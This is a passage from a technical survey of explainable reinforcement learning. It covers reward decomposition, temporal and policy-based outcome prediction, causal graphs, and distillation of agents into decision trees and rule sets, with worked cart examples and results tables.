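These examples show that experts can use reward decomposition to find faults. Anderson and colleagues (2020) later tested it on laypeople, and Towers has also run user studies. The charts do not show which parts of the state contribute to each reward. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) try to add this in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* by learning the factors in the state that lead to the agent's actions and rewards.

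### When the agent expects each reward

Reward types also leave out timing. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, describe a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. Their method, Temporal Reward Decomposition (TRD), replaces each total with a list of the discounted rewards that the agent expects at each step:

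- **Up:** 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
- **Down:** 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

Both routes offer 4 points, but the coins arrive sooner and lose less to discounting.

In general, the list has *N* entries for the next *N* rewards and a final entry for everything after them:

$$q(s,a) = \Big(\mathbb{E}[R_t],\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}],\ \ldots,\ \gamma^{N-1}\mathbb{E}[R_{t+N-1}],\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=N}^{\infty}\gamma^i R_{t+i}\Big]\Big)$$

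The averages are for an agent that takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. The entries add up to the Q-value because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the rewards depend on one another. The agent can add up each list and choose an action in the usual way. The list can't be recovered from the Q-value alone, since many lists add up to 3.52.

Training uses the fact that a reward three steps away will be two steps away after the next action. The target for the first entry is the reward just received. The targets for the others are the next state's list, discounted and shifted along by one place, with the last two entries merged. Training the network only on the total did not produce correct lists. For long tasks, each entry can cover several steps, so 6 five-step entries reach as far as 30 one-step entries.

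Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents to produce these lists. The new agents first learned from the old agents' recorded play and then practised in the games. With 25 future rewards, they scored slightly higher than the originals:

| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324.0 | 1,444.0 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,433.0 | 2,756.0 |

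The improvement may come from the extra training, which included 4 million steps of play, rather than from TRD. Training ran about 10% slower than for an ordinary agent. The results show that an agent can produce the lists without playing worse, but each list explains the new agent rather than the original. The two agents' total Q-values were close, but agents with the same totals could still expect the rewards at different times.

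In one Space Invaders frame, the retrained agent predicted a reward about every 8 or 9 steps. The first two predictions were sharp peaks, while the later ones spread over several steps. Because each reward in this setting is either 0 or 1, the height of a peak is also the agent's estimated probability of getting a reward at that step.

TRD can also make a separate saliency map for each future reward, whereas an ordinary map of the Q-value would blend them. In a Breakout frame, the map for the next step highlighted the ball, while the map for 40 steps ahead put more weight on the bricks.

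A 40-step list of expected rewards can still omit when most of the reward should arrive. Towers and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.99, and 0.99 to the power of 40 is about 0.67. If rewards arrived at a steady rate forever, the final entry would combine about two thirds of the Q-value into a single number.

### Predicting events for a fixed policy

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, also predict the future one step at a time, but they do not change the agent. Temporal Policy Decomposition (TPD) trains a separate model to predict what follows from an action under an existing policy. The outcome *o* can be a reward or any event that the user defines:

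$$O_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[o(s_h,a_h,s_{h+1}) \mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\right]$$

This is the average outcome *h* steps after the action. If *o* is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the average is the event's probability.

The model learns the total outcome over one step, two steps and so on. Subtracting each total from the next, and undoing the discount, gives the outcome at a single step. *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis and colleagues, 2019) introduced this way of learning to make training more stable. The method can use data from a different, more exploratory policy, so TPD can also predict the outcomes of actions that the agent would normally avoid.

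Ruggeri and colleagues tested TPD on a simulated taxi with limited fuel. On each move, the taxi has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic, which uses fuel without moving it. With 10 units of fuel, the predictions show the taxi collecting its passenger at step 4 or 5 and dropping them off at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, they show it refuelling first and collecting the passenger at about step 18 or later. Comparing the two cases shows the fuel level at which the policy changes its plan and the risk from traffic, which an observer could not see from the taxi's position.

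The taxi world is small enough to calculate the exact probabilities, so the researchers could check the predictions. The mean squared errors were all below 0.001, and they concluded that the explanations are reliable. The largest errors are less reassuring:

| Event | Largest error, chosen actions | Largest error, other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Pickup | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Drop-off | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.17 | 0.34 |
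| Movement | 0.28 | 0.78 |

An error of 0.44 could make an unlikely drop-off appear probable. For all four events, the largest errors are bigger for actions the policy would not choose, and any answer to "why not go east instead?" depends on those predictions. TPD also ignores everything after its last step, whereas TRD keeps it as a single total.

### Which states does the agent expect to reach?

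Instead of rewards, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, show the states that the agent expects to visit. Their *belief map* **H** contains, for every state and action, the discounted number of times that the agent expects to be in that state and take that action. The agent learns it alongside its Q-values with an almost identical update:

$$\mathbf{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s,a) + \alpha\left(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s',a^*) - \mathbf{H}(s,a)\right)$$

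The term **1** counts the current visit, and *a*\* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. If both tables start at zero, multiplying the expected visits by their rewards and adding up the results always gives the exact Q-value. Neural networks start from random numbers, so this guarantee doesn't hold for them.

Yau and colleagues also proved that a trained agent's Q-values do not, in general, determine its expected states. In their example, the agent can take either of two branches, and the best outcome on each is worth 2. Both actions therefore have a Q-value of 2, which does not show which branch the agent is expected to take. An engineer with a simulator can still run the agent and watch where it goes, but what it does now may differ from the experience that produced its Q-values.

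Tsuchiya and colleagues (2023) reduce the detail by having the user name a few types of state in advance. According to Saulières, the agent then learns a Q-value for each type, much as in reward decomposition.

### Chances of success and likely sequences

A robot could explain a left turn by reporting that its Q-value is −0.181. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, argue that most people would find "a 73.6% probability of reaching the goal" much easier to understand. They estimate this probability in three ways:

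- **From memory:** count how often the robot took the action in that state, and divide the number of times that the attempt ended at the goal by the total.
- **By learning:** train a second set of values for the probability of success alongside the Q-values.
- **By introspection:** calculate the probability from the Q-values, using a logarithm.

The memory method is the baseline for the other two. Both gave results similar to the baseline's across three simulated robot tasks, and *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022) notes that introspection needs no extra memory.

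However, the memory method counts attempts from the whole of training. If an action succeeded in 40 of its first 100 attempts and 95 of the next 100, the method would give a success rate of 67.5%, although the trained robot now succeeds about 95% of the time. Introspection, which relies on Q-values, may make a distant but safe goal look risky, because in a task with a single reward at the goal, a Q-value falls both when success is less likely and when the goal is further away.

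Reward decomposition does not show how likely an outcome is. Ignoring discounting, the cart's stranding value of −7 could mean a 70% chance of a 10-point penalty or a 10% chance of a 70-point penalty. If the cart left at once, it would probably run flat in the first case and arrive in the second. A probability alone, however, would not show how bad it is to run flat.

Showing a single sequence of future events can hide a risk. Van der Waa and colleagues (2018) compare the most likely sequence under the agent's policy with the one a person had expected. Ruggeri and colleagues object that this leaves out much of what could happen when outcomes depend partly on chance. If leaving without charging carries a 10% risk of a flat battery, the most likely sequence is still a successful delivery, so charging looks pointless. Saulières and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by showing the best, worst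 and most probable sequences.

### Following a chain of causes

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) explain an action through the changes that connect it to a reward. Their *action influence model* is a graph of variables joined by arrows, and each arrow is labelled with the action that produces the effect. For the cart, an arrow labelled "charge" might lead to the battery level, and an arrow labelled "go to the shelf" might lead from the battery level to completed deliveries.

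A person draws the graph, and during training the method fits an equation to each arrow to estimate the size of the effect. To answer "why charge?", it follows the arrows from the action to a reward and reports only the beginning and end of the chain, which keeps the answer short when the chain is long. The answer here would be "to raise the battery level, because the goal is to complete deliveries."

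To answer a "why not?" question, the method compares the chain for the action taken with the chain for the alternative. In one example, a person asks why an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II built a supply depot instead of a barracks. The agent has one depot, and the model estimates that building a barracks would make sense with three. The answer is therefore that the agent built the depot to have more of them, with the eventual aim of destroying enemy units and buildings.

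Madumal and colleagues tested these explanations on 120 people, divided evenly into four groups. Participants watched five clips of the agent playing and could ask why it had or had not taken an action. They then predicted its next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer earned 0.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal, short version | 10.90 |
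| Causal, detailed version | 10.20 |
| Variable that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The short causal explanations did significantly better than both alternatives without a causal chain. Their lead of 2.4 points over no explanation equals roughly one more correct answer out of eight. The scores were modest, since answering "I don't know" every time would earn 8 points. The detailed version was not significantly better than either alternative, so adding more of the graph did not clearly help.

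Trust did not improve significantly on any of four measures: how confident people felt in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe they found it. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that it was not a trustworthy player. If it played poorly, understanding it better should not have made people trust it more.

### Learning the graph from data

Drawing the graph by hand requires someone who already knows how the environment works. A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Madumal and colleagues, 2020), adds decision trees and explains how one action creates the opportunity for another. Cruz and colleagues point out that it still needs a known causal model.

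Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learn the graph from the agent's experience. Their method draws an arrow from one variable to another if a statistical test finds that the first still helps to predict the next value of the second when all the remaining variables are known. A neural network then learns how strongly each arrow applies under each action. In an artificial environment with misleading correlations, the method identified 99.3% of the dependencies correctly, compared with 90.0% when the network had to find them without the tests.

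A learned graph can contain only relationships that appear in the agent's experience. In a StarCraft II task about building soldiers, the method correctly found that soldiers require barracks and that barracks require supply depots. But it missed the link between the number of workers and the amount of money they collect, because the agent had not tried building more workers often enough. This gap would mislead someone using the graph as a guide to the game, but an engineer could use it to see what the agent had failed to explore.

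In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) drop the connection between arrows and individual actions. They argue that in games where a player controls many units at once, arrows for individual actions mostly repeat what each unit is obviously doing. Their graphs instead link broader quantities, such as the number of barracks and the number of enemy soldiers. The method estimates how a change in one quantity affects the next change in another, holding the rest constant, and keeps a link if at least 97.5% of its estimates have the same sign.

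They tested the graphs by using them to predict the agent's actions. In a simplified strategy game, the predictions were right 86.0% of the time, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree. In Cart Pole, the tree did better, with 94.1% against the graphs' 91.4%. The test left out moments when the graph had no link leading to the action.

Eight experienced strategy game players also predicted what would happen next. They answered all eight questions correctly with the causal graphs, but only four of eight with SHAP scores, even though they could also look back at earlier states when using SHAP. Zhang and colleagues call this evidence exploratory because there were so few participants. One player initially thought two opposing arrows between a pair of unit types were a contradiction, but they represented a choice of which unit to build.

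### What someone has to supply

Causal methods that learn the graph still need a person to choose the variables. Yu and colleagues reduced hundreds of StarCraft II variables to six, and Zhang and colleagues asked experts to choose theirs. If an important variable is left out, it cannot appear in the explanation, and leaving it out may make two other variables look causally linked when they only share a cause.

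Reward decomposition only works when the reward divides into meaningful types. If the only reward in Go is for winning, there is nothing to divide. TRD would not help much either, because its list of expected rewards would contain zeros until the end of the game fell within the steps it covers. These methods would have added little to the Q-value for AlphaGo's 37th move, but a likely sequence of moves might have shown the purpose of the move.

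The methods differ more in whether they require retraining. Milani and colleagues note that the designer has to split the reward before training starts, and the agent also has to learn belief maps alongside its Q-values. TPD works on a trained policy, but it needs enough experience of actions that the policy seldom takes. The same approach could estimate the reward types for an existing agent, if each type can still be calculated separately. The results would describe the consequences of the agent's policy, which may not match the agent's internal estimates.

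### When the agent's expectations are wrong

Suppose engineers give the cart a bigger battery after training, but its sensor still reports "low" at the same percentage. The cart could now reach the far shelf safely, but its stranding value for leaving would stay at −7 until further learning corrected it. "It charges to avoid getting stranded" would still correctly explain the choice, even though the danger no longer exists. Someone deciding whether to override the cart would need to know the actual risk, while someone repairing it would need to see the outdated estimate.

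The methods differ in which of these they describe:

| Method | Source of the explanation |
|---|---|
| Reward decomposition and TRD | Estimates that the agent uses to choose its actions |
| Belief map | States behind the agent's Q-values, learned during training |
| TPD | Separate predictions of what follows under the agent's policy |
| Success probability from memory | Record of what happened during training |
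| Action influence model | Causal graph drawn by a person, with effects estimated from data |
| CausalXRL | Patterns in recorded games |

Decomposing a value estimate does not always explain why an agent chose an action. In PPO and some other algorithms, the value estimate guides training but does not select the action, so decomposing it shows what the agent expects but not that this expectation led to the action.

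Comparing an agent's expectations with actual results can reveal a fault. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent well and another on a small, fixed set of past games. They compared each agent's belief map with simulations of its play. The poorly trained agent overestimated its chance of going over 21 if it took another card, so it tended to stop too early. Simulations alone would have shown the early stopping, but not the mistaken expectation behind it.

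## Distilling an agent into a decision tree

Expected outcome methods usually explain one action at a time. Agent distillation is meant to describe the whole policy, most often with a decision tree. A tree begins with a yes-or-no question about a feature, such as whether the battery is below 30%. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which gives the action to take. The questions and leaves are called nodes.

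### Learning from the agent's recorded decisions

In the simplest approach, engineers run the agent, record each state with the action it chose, and give these pairs to a tree-building program. CART, a standard one, tries the possible questions about the state and keeps the one that best separates the actions. It repeats this within each of the two resulting groups until every group contains a single action or the tree reaches a size limit. CART never revises an earlier question, so its trees can be larger than necessary.

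The tree for the warehouse cart needs only two questions, one about the battery and one about the shelf. Most agents face far more states, so a tree small enough to read will mispredict the agent's action in some of them.

These errors can multiply because the recorded states are the ones that the agent visits. After one wrong move, the tree may end up in a state that the agent never gets into, where it has no example to follow. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Suppose that a copy errs with probability ε in the states the agent visits, and that a task lasts *T* steps, each costing at most 1 point. If *J* is the total expected cost, then

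$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{agent}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, isolated mistakes would lower the score by about 1 point in total. The formula allows for a loss of up to 100 points because one early mistake can spoil every later step. This is a worst case, but some tasks come close to it.

Ross and colleagues saw the problem in two games. In a kart racing game, they trained a program on a person's steering. Recording more laps did not help, because the laps were all alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle. The program trained to copy it often got stuck against obstacles, because its training data had no examples of getting unstuck.

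Their solution, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), lets the copy play and records what the expert would have done in the states the copy reaches. It adds these examples to the data, trains a new copy on all of it, and repeats. Finally, it keeps the copy that did best in validation. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track. The copies in these games were simple linear models, but the method also works with trees. It suits distillation particularly well because a trained network can label far more states than a person could.

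### VIPER and the cost of a mistake

DAgger in its basic form counts all mismatches equally, although some matter much more than others. VIPER, the best-known method for distilling agents into trees, adds a weight for each state. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, define it as

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here *V*(*s*) is the value of the action that the agent would take, and the second term is the value of the worst action available. For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this is the same gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses to select important states. VIPER works as follows:

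1. Run the current policy for a set number of episodes. In the first round this is the agent itself, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Record every state reached, along with the action the agent would take there, and add these pairs to the data.
3. Draw a sample from all the data, choosing each pair with a probability proportional to the weight of its state.
4. Use CART to fit a tree to the sample.
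5. After the last round, return the tree that performed best in validation.

Suppose that the cart visits its four states equally often and that the tree may ask only one question. In the order of the original table, the weights are 4, 2, 1 and 4. The best tree for each question gets one state wrong, and so does a tree that asks nothing and always goes to the shelf:

| Tree | State it gets wrong | Errors | Weighted error |
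|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to the shelf | Low battery, far shelf | 1 | 4 |
| Charge if the shelf is far | High battery, far shelf | 1 | 2 |
| Charge if the battery is low | Low battery, near shelf | 1 | 1 |

Counting errors gives no reason to prefer any of these trees, even though the first would leave the cart stranded. With the weights, VIPER picks the battery question. The resulting cart sometimes charges when it could have made a quick delivery, which costs only 1 point. (CART actually scores a question by how mixed the resulting groups are, but that leads to the same choice here.)

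The cart has only two actions, so a state's weight equals the expected return lost by taking the wrong one. With more actions, the weight equals the return lost by taking the worst one, so VIPER may give a large weight to a state where the tree's likely mistake is harmless.

Bastani and colleagues proved that weighting improves on DAgger's guarantee, but the proof requires a kind of loss function that decision trees do not have, so VIPER is a heuristic when applied to trees. When an agent has no Q-values to supply the weights, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives each action. This measures how strongly the agent prefers one action, which may not reflect how harmful a mistake would be.

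### Tree sizes and scores

Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with DAgger on Atari Pong, where the best possible score is 21. The original agent was a deep Q-network that played from images, but the trees received a short list of numbers, such as the ball's position and speed.

| Score reached | Nodes needed with VIPER | Nodes needed with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
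| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Among trees with a perfect score, VIPER's is about a tenth of the size of DAgger's. In another task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, a tree with a single question and two leaves was enough for a perfect score. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER produced a tree of 9,757 nodes that scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

Later work qualifies these results. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) tuned VIPER on four tasks, and the best settings it found used the weighting on two of them. Its agents used PPO, which does not learn Q-values, so the weights may have been less informative than in Pong.

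### Proving that a tree is safe

The V in VIPER stands for "verifiability", and Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can check them. Each leaf assigns one action to a region of states with simple boundaries, so a verification program can check a whole region at once instead of testing states one at a time.

One check measured how much a Pong state has to change before the decision tree chooses a different action. This took just under 3 seconds for each of five states. Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, ran the same check on a network policy. It took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

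They also tried to prove that a tree could never lose a simplified version of Pong, in which the opponent is a wall. This only requires showing that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps. The tree had 31 nodes and a perfect score in testing, but the verifier found that it could lose when the ball started near the edge, because the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Either adding one question at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem. With either fix, the verifier proved in under 5 seconds that the player never loses.

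The proofs depend on a model of the game or machine. For the pole-balancing task, the safety proof covered only the first ten time steps and used simplified physics. The researchers could not prove that a tree never loses at Atari Pong, because they had no exact description of how the game works.

### Richer leaves, questions and inputs

A leaf can predict a Q-value, an estimate of how good an action is, instead of naming an action. The trees by Jhunjhunwala that surveys classify so differently work this way. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) builds one tree per action and puts a weighted sum of the state's features in each leaf. The weights show how the estimate changes within the leaf's region. In Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, one extracted rule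 covers a car that has almost stopped on the left slope. Pushing right has the highest Q-value there because it builds up speed for the climb on the other side.

These trees show how much the agent prefers one action to another, which a tree that predicts only actions cannot do. But in the three games tested, they had between about 230 and 660 leaves, each with its own formula.

Each question in an *oblique* tree can involve several features, because it compares a weighted sum of them with a threshold. If a low battery and a far shelf each count as 1, the question "is the sum greater than 1.5?" is enough to copy the cart's policy perfectly, while an ordinary tree needs two questions. Saulières describes an oblique method by Dai and colleagues (2022) whose trees have 1.1% as many parameters as the original network. However, a question that adds 0.3 times a speed to 1.7 times an angle is harder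 to understand than one about speed alone.

To avoid a tree that tests single pixels, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) convert each game screen into a list of sprites (the small pictures that make up characters and objects) and their positions, and fit the tree to this list. The agent still uses the pixels, so the two models receive different information. If the agent relies on something missing from the list, such as a flicker in the background, the tree can't show it and may attribute the action to a nearby object instead.

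When agents share a space, the right action for one depends on what the others do. If two carts are heading for the same charger, a mistake in one cart's tree can put the other cart in a situation its own tree handles badly. *MAVIPER* (2022) adapts VIPER by growing all the agents' trees together, using the unfinished trees to predict what the other agents will do.

### Learning a tree without copying an agent

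*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that if no tree can closely approximate the agent, the distilled tree will perform poorly. Better sampling cannot fix this. Another tree might do well at the same task with a different strategy, but distillation does not search for one because it only trains the tree to imitate the agent.

Early methods for learning trees directly performed poorly. Bastani and colleagues tested an older method, which repeatedly refits a tree during learning, on their pole-balancing task. It scored 104 out of 200 points after 200,000 attempts, while VIPER scored 200. One difficulty is that a yes-or-no question provides no useful gradient for training, because a tiny shift in its threshold usually changes no decisions and occasionally flips one.

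Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, use graded questions instead. Each node sends a state mostly one way or the other, according to

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\beta \cdot x - \phi)}}$$

where *x* is the list of features, β holds their weights, φ is the threshold and α sets how sharply the answer switches from 0 to 1. A small change in any of these now changes the output a little, so the agent can learn the tree much as it would learn a network. In a small test problem, Silva and colleagues found that Q-learning could settle on wrong thresholds, so they trained the trees with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly.

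A graded tree is hard to read because every leaf contributes something to every decision. The final step therefore keeps only the feature with the largest weight in each node, turns the question into a strict yes or no, and reduces each leaf to one action. In some tasks this step is very costly:

| Task | Graded tree | Readable tree | Neural network | Tree from plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
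| Cart Pole | 500 | 499.5 | 500 | 66.3 |
| Lunar Lander | 97.9 | −88 | 87.7 | −280.9 |
| Wildfire tracking | −32.0 | −36.4 | −86.7 | −67.9 |
| StarCraft II battle | 6.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 | −3.0 |

The readable tree for Cart Pole is competitive with the best network, but the one for Lunar Lander lost about 186 points in the conversion and ended up far behind. Silva and colleagues describe both as competitive. The comparison with the trees in the last column also favours their method, because those trees learned from recorded pairs alone, without the corrections that DAgger and VIPER add.

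The wildfire result shows the advantage of a readable policy. In the simulation, drones follow fires that always spread from the southeast to the northwest. The tree contains no moves to the south or east, so a reader can see that it would fail if the wind changed.

### Can people follow the trees?

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for Cart Pole: a decision tree, a list of rules and a simplified neural network. For each policy, participants looked at five states, worked out what the agent would do, and rated how understandable and usable the policy was. They rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them. Afterwards they saw the full network and consistently said they would have given up if asked to use it.

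The study supports the claim that people can work through a small tree by hand more easily than even a simplified network, but it does not show that they understood why the policy works. Its main results cover ratings and time, not how many predictions were correct. Silva and colleagues also used small trees that they trained directly, so the findings may not apply to a distilled tree with hundreds of nodes.

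### Paying for each question

To learn a tree directly, *Iterative Bounding MDPs* instead changes the problem so that any policy that solves it can be written as a tree. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) explain and test this method in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*. At first the agent observes only the possible range of each feature. It can then test whether a feature is above some threshold, which narrows the range but incurs a small penalty, or take a real action, which resets the ranges. If the agent's choice depends only on the current ranges, the tests form the branches of a tree and the real actions form the leaves.

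The penalty controls the size of the tree. In the cart example, we treat each decision separately and assume all four states are equally common. Asking about the battery, and then about distance only if the battery is low, takes 1.5 questions on average and leads to no mistakes. Asking only about the battery loses 0.25 points on average, and asking nothing loses 1 point. The agent should therefore use the two-question tree if the penalty per question is below 0.5 points, ask only about the battery if it is between 0.5 and 0.75, and ask nothing if it is higher.

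During training, one network estimates values from the full state while another chooses actions using only the ranges. This keeps much of the power of deep learning without requiring a tree to imitate an agent that has already been trained.

Kohler and colleagues found that training an agent to build a decision tree by choosing which questions to ask often fails in practice. They tested deep learning methods on seven very easy problems, in which the agent had to sort 16 data points into two classes and a tree with two levels of questions could do so perfectly. None of the methods found the best tree consistently, and a common failure was a tree with no questions. Each question brings an immediate penalty and helps only if the right questions and action follow, so the agent learned to stop asking before it discovered a useful sequence.

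When the researchers replaced the networks with exact tables and calculations, the same approach found the best tree every time. The errors therefore came from approximating the policy and its values with networks, not from how the problem was set up. The researchers also found a reliable method for classification problems, where the agent's answer does not affect which data point comes next. They left open whether a reliable method exists for tasks with a sequence of decisions, such as the cart's.

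### When is a tree small enough?

VIPER's perfect Pong player is a decision tree with 769 nodes, 385 of which are leaves if every question has two answers. Few people would read the whole tree, but someone who wants to know why the paddle moved up in one state only needs the questions on the path to one leaf. That is about nine questions if the tree is well balanced.

Kohler and colleagues distinguish the length of a path from the size of the whole tree. A tree can therefore give good local explanations even when it is too large to serve as a global one. The half-cheetah tree, with almost 4,900 leaves, is hard to defend as a description of the robot's overall behaviour, although a computer may still be able to verify it.

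### A closer copy can play worse

The three cart trees with one mistake all have a fidelity of 0.75, but they lose 1, 2 and 4 points through their mistakes. Bastani and colleagues construct a more extreme case. An agent walks left along a row of states and, just before the end, steps down to collect a prize. One copy always goes left, so it matches the agent everywhere except in that one state but gets nothing. Another always goes right, which the agent would almost never do, but it reaches a second prize worth nearly as much as the first.

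The same thing happens in real experiments. Liu and colleagues measured how closely several kinds of tree matched a network's Q-values in Mountain Car, and how well each tree controlled the car. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Method | Average error in Q-values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | −126.43 |
| M5 with formulas in the leaves | 0.183 | −178.72 |
| M5 with constants in the leaves | 0.265 | −200.00 |
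| CART | 0.284 | −157.19 |
| Liu and colleagues' tree | 0.467 | −154.57 |

Of the four trees, Liu and colleagues' drove best, although it had the largest error in imitating the network. All four were fitted to recordings of the network's training, including its poor early play. The other three methods gave equal weight to all of the recordings, while Liu and colleagues' gave more weight to later play, when the network had become skilled. In Cart Pole, their tree had both the lowest error and the best score, so fidelity and performance do not always conflict.

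Whether reward or fidelity matters more depends on how people will use the tree. If the tree will control the cart, its reward matters most, and disagreements with the old agent may be harmless or even useful. If the network stays in control and the tree is used to explain it, the tree needs high fidelity even if its reward is high, since it may have earned that reward by choosing different actions from the network.

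### Programs, rules and regions

Distillation can also produce programs. Saulières describes how Verma and colleagues (2018) search within a limited programming language for a short program that imitates a trained agent. A 2019 follow-up alternates between improving a neural network and finding the program closest to it. This lets the network move towards strategies that a program can express, which ordinary distillation does not. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) distill Atari agents into oblique trees and convert the trees into Python code, so an engineer can correct a bad rule by editing a line.

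*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) extracts logical rules from an agent's behaviour, using descriptive terms that people supply. It also proposes new measures for these rules. One of them, the *activation rate*, measures how well the rules for a particular action match what the agent does, which can reveal failures that an overall fidelity score hides. For example, if a cart charges in only 5% of the states it visits, rules that never predict charging could still have a fidelity of 0.95, but the activation rate for charging would show the failure. Other measures compare two sets of rules, for instance to track how a policy changes during training.

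Trees and rules are awkward for agents that choose a quantity, such as how hard to push, because each leaf normally holds one fixed value. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, from 2025, divides the states into regions and gives each region a simple formula. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* develops this idea by giving each region a central point and assigning each state to the region with the nearest centre, an arrangement known as a Voronoi diagram.

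The method starts with one formula for all the states and fits it to recordings of the agent. It then uses the agent's own value network, the critic, to find states where the formula's action has a low value. It groups these states, places new centres among them, fits the formulas again and repeats. The paper compares this with placing new centres at random:

| Task | Original agent's return | Critic-guided: return | Critic-guided: regions | Random: return | Random: regions |
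|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
| Two-legged walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

The critic reduces the number of regions by about 45% to 70%, with little loss of performance in the first three tasks. One Mountain Car policy had only three regions. In the middle region, the formula pushes the car left when it is standing still and right once it is rolling right fast enough. Near the top of the right-hand hill, the policy applies full power.

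The results for the walker are much less encouraging. The copy loses more than a quarter of the original agent's return. It is also hard to read. The state has 24 features and each action has four parts, so the formulas for about 117 regions contain more than 11,000 numbers. The paper acknowledges that the boundaries between regions may also be too complex to give any insight.

Two features of the method may limit its performance. It learns only from recordings of the original agent, so it has no protection against the drift that DAgger corrects. It also looks for low values rather than large gaps between the formula's action and the agent's. When the battery is low, charging is worth 6 to the warehouse cart both when the shelf is far and charging is right, and when the shelf is near and charging is a mistake. The critic's value alone can't distinguish these cases, whereas VIPER's weight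 compares actions within the same state.

### Does the tree explain the agent or replace it?

In the simplified Pong game, the verifier found a position where the tree loses but the original network does not, so the tree misdescribed the network there. Bastani and colleagues note that they could not tell whether the network had other weaknesses. A proof about a tree applies only to the tree, so a company that wants the guarantee has to let the tree make the decisions. This would not lower the score in Pong, and would lower it by about 4% in half-cheetah. The tree's fidelity to the network would then no longer matter, because the tree would be the policy.

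*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses decision trees to explain an agent's *shield*, a program that blocks any action with too high a risk of breaking a safety rule. It does not replace the agent with a tree. A single tree for the whole shield would be too large to read, so the method uses several smaller ones. The first sorts states into safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe. The second shows which actions the shield allows in the current kind of state, and a third traces what could happen after a blocked action.

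In their example, a vehicle is 4 metres from an obstacle, and an operator asks why it is not allowed to keep its speed. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second shows that only braking is allowed below 5 metres. The third shows that at its current speed the vehicle would be 2 metres from the obstacle after one step, too close to avoid a collision even by braking.

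The trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shield, and the agent keeps all its skill because it still makes the decisions. The method requires a model of the environment, but so does the shield. The trees explain why an action is forbidden, but not why the agent chooses one permitted action over another.

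## What people learn from each kind of explanation

Researchers can compare a saliency map with a decision tree in a user study by giving people the same task with each, although the two explanations' fidelity scores are not comparable. Few studies have compared different kinds of explanation this way, and their results depend heavily on the task.

### What people say they prefer

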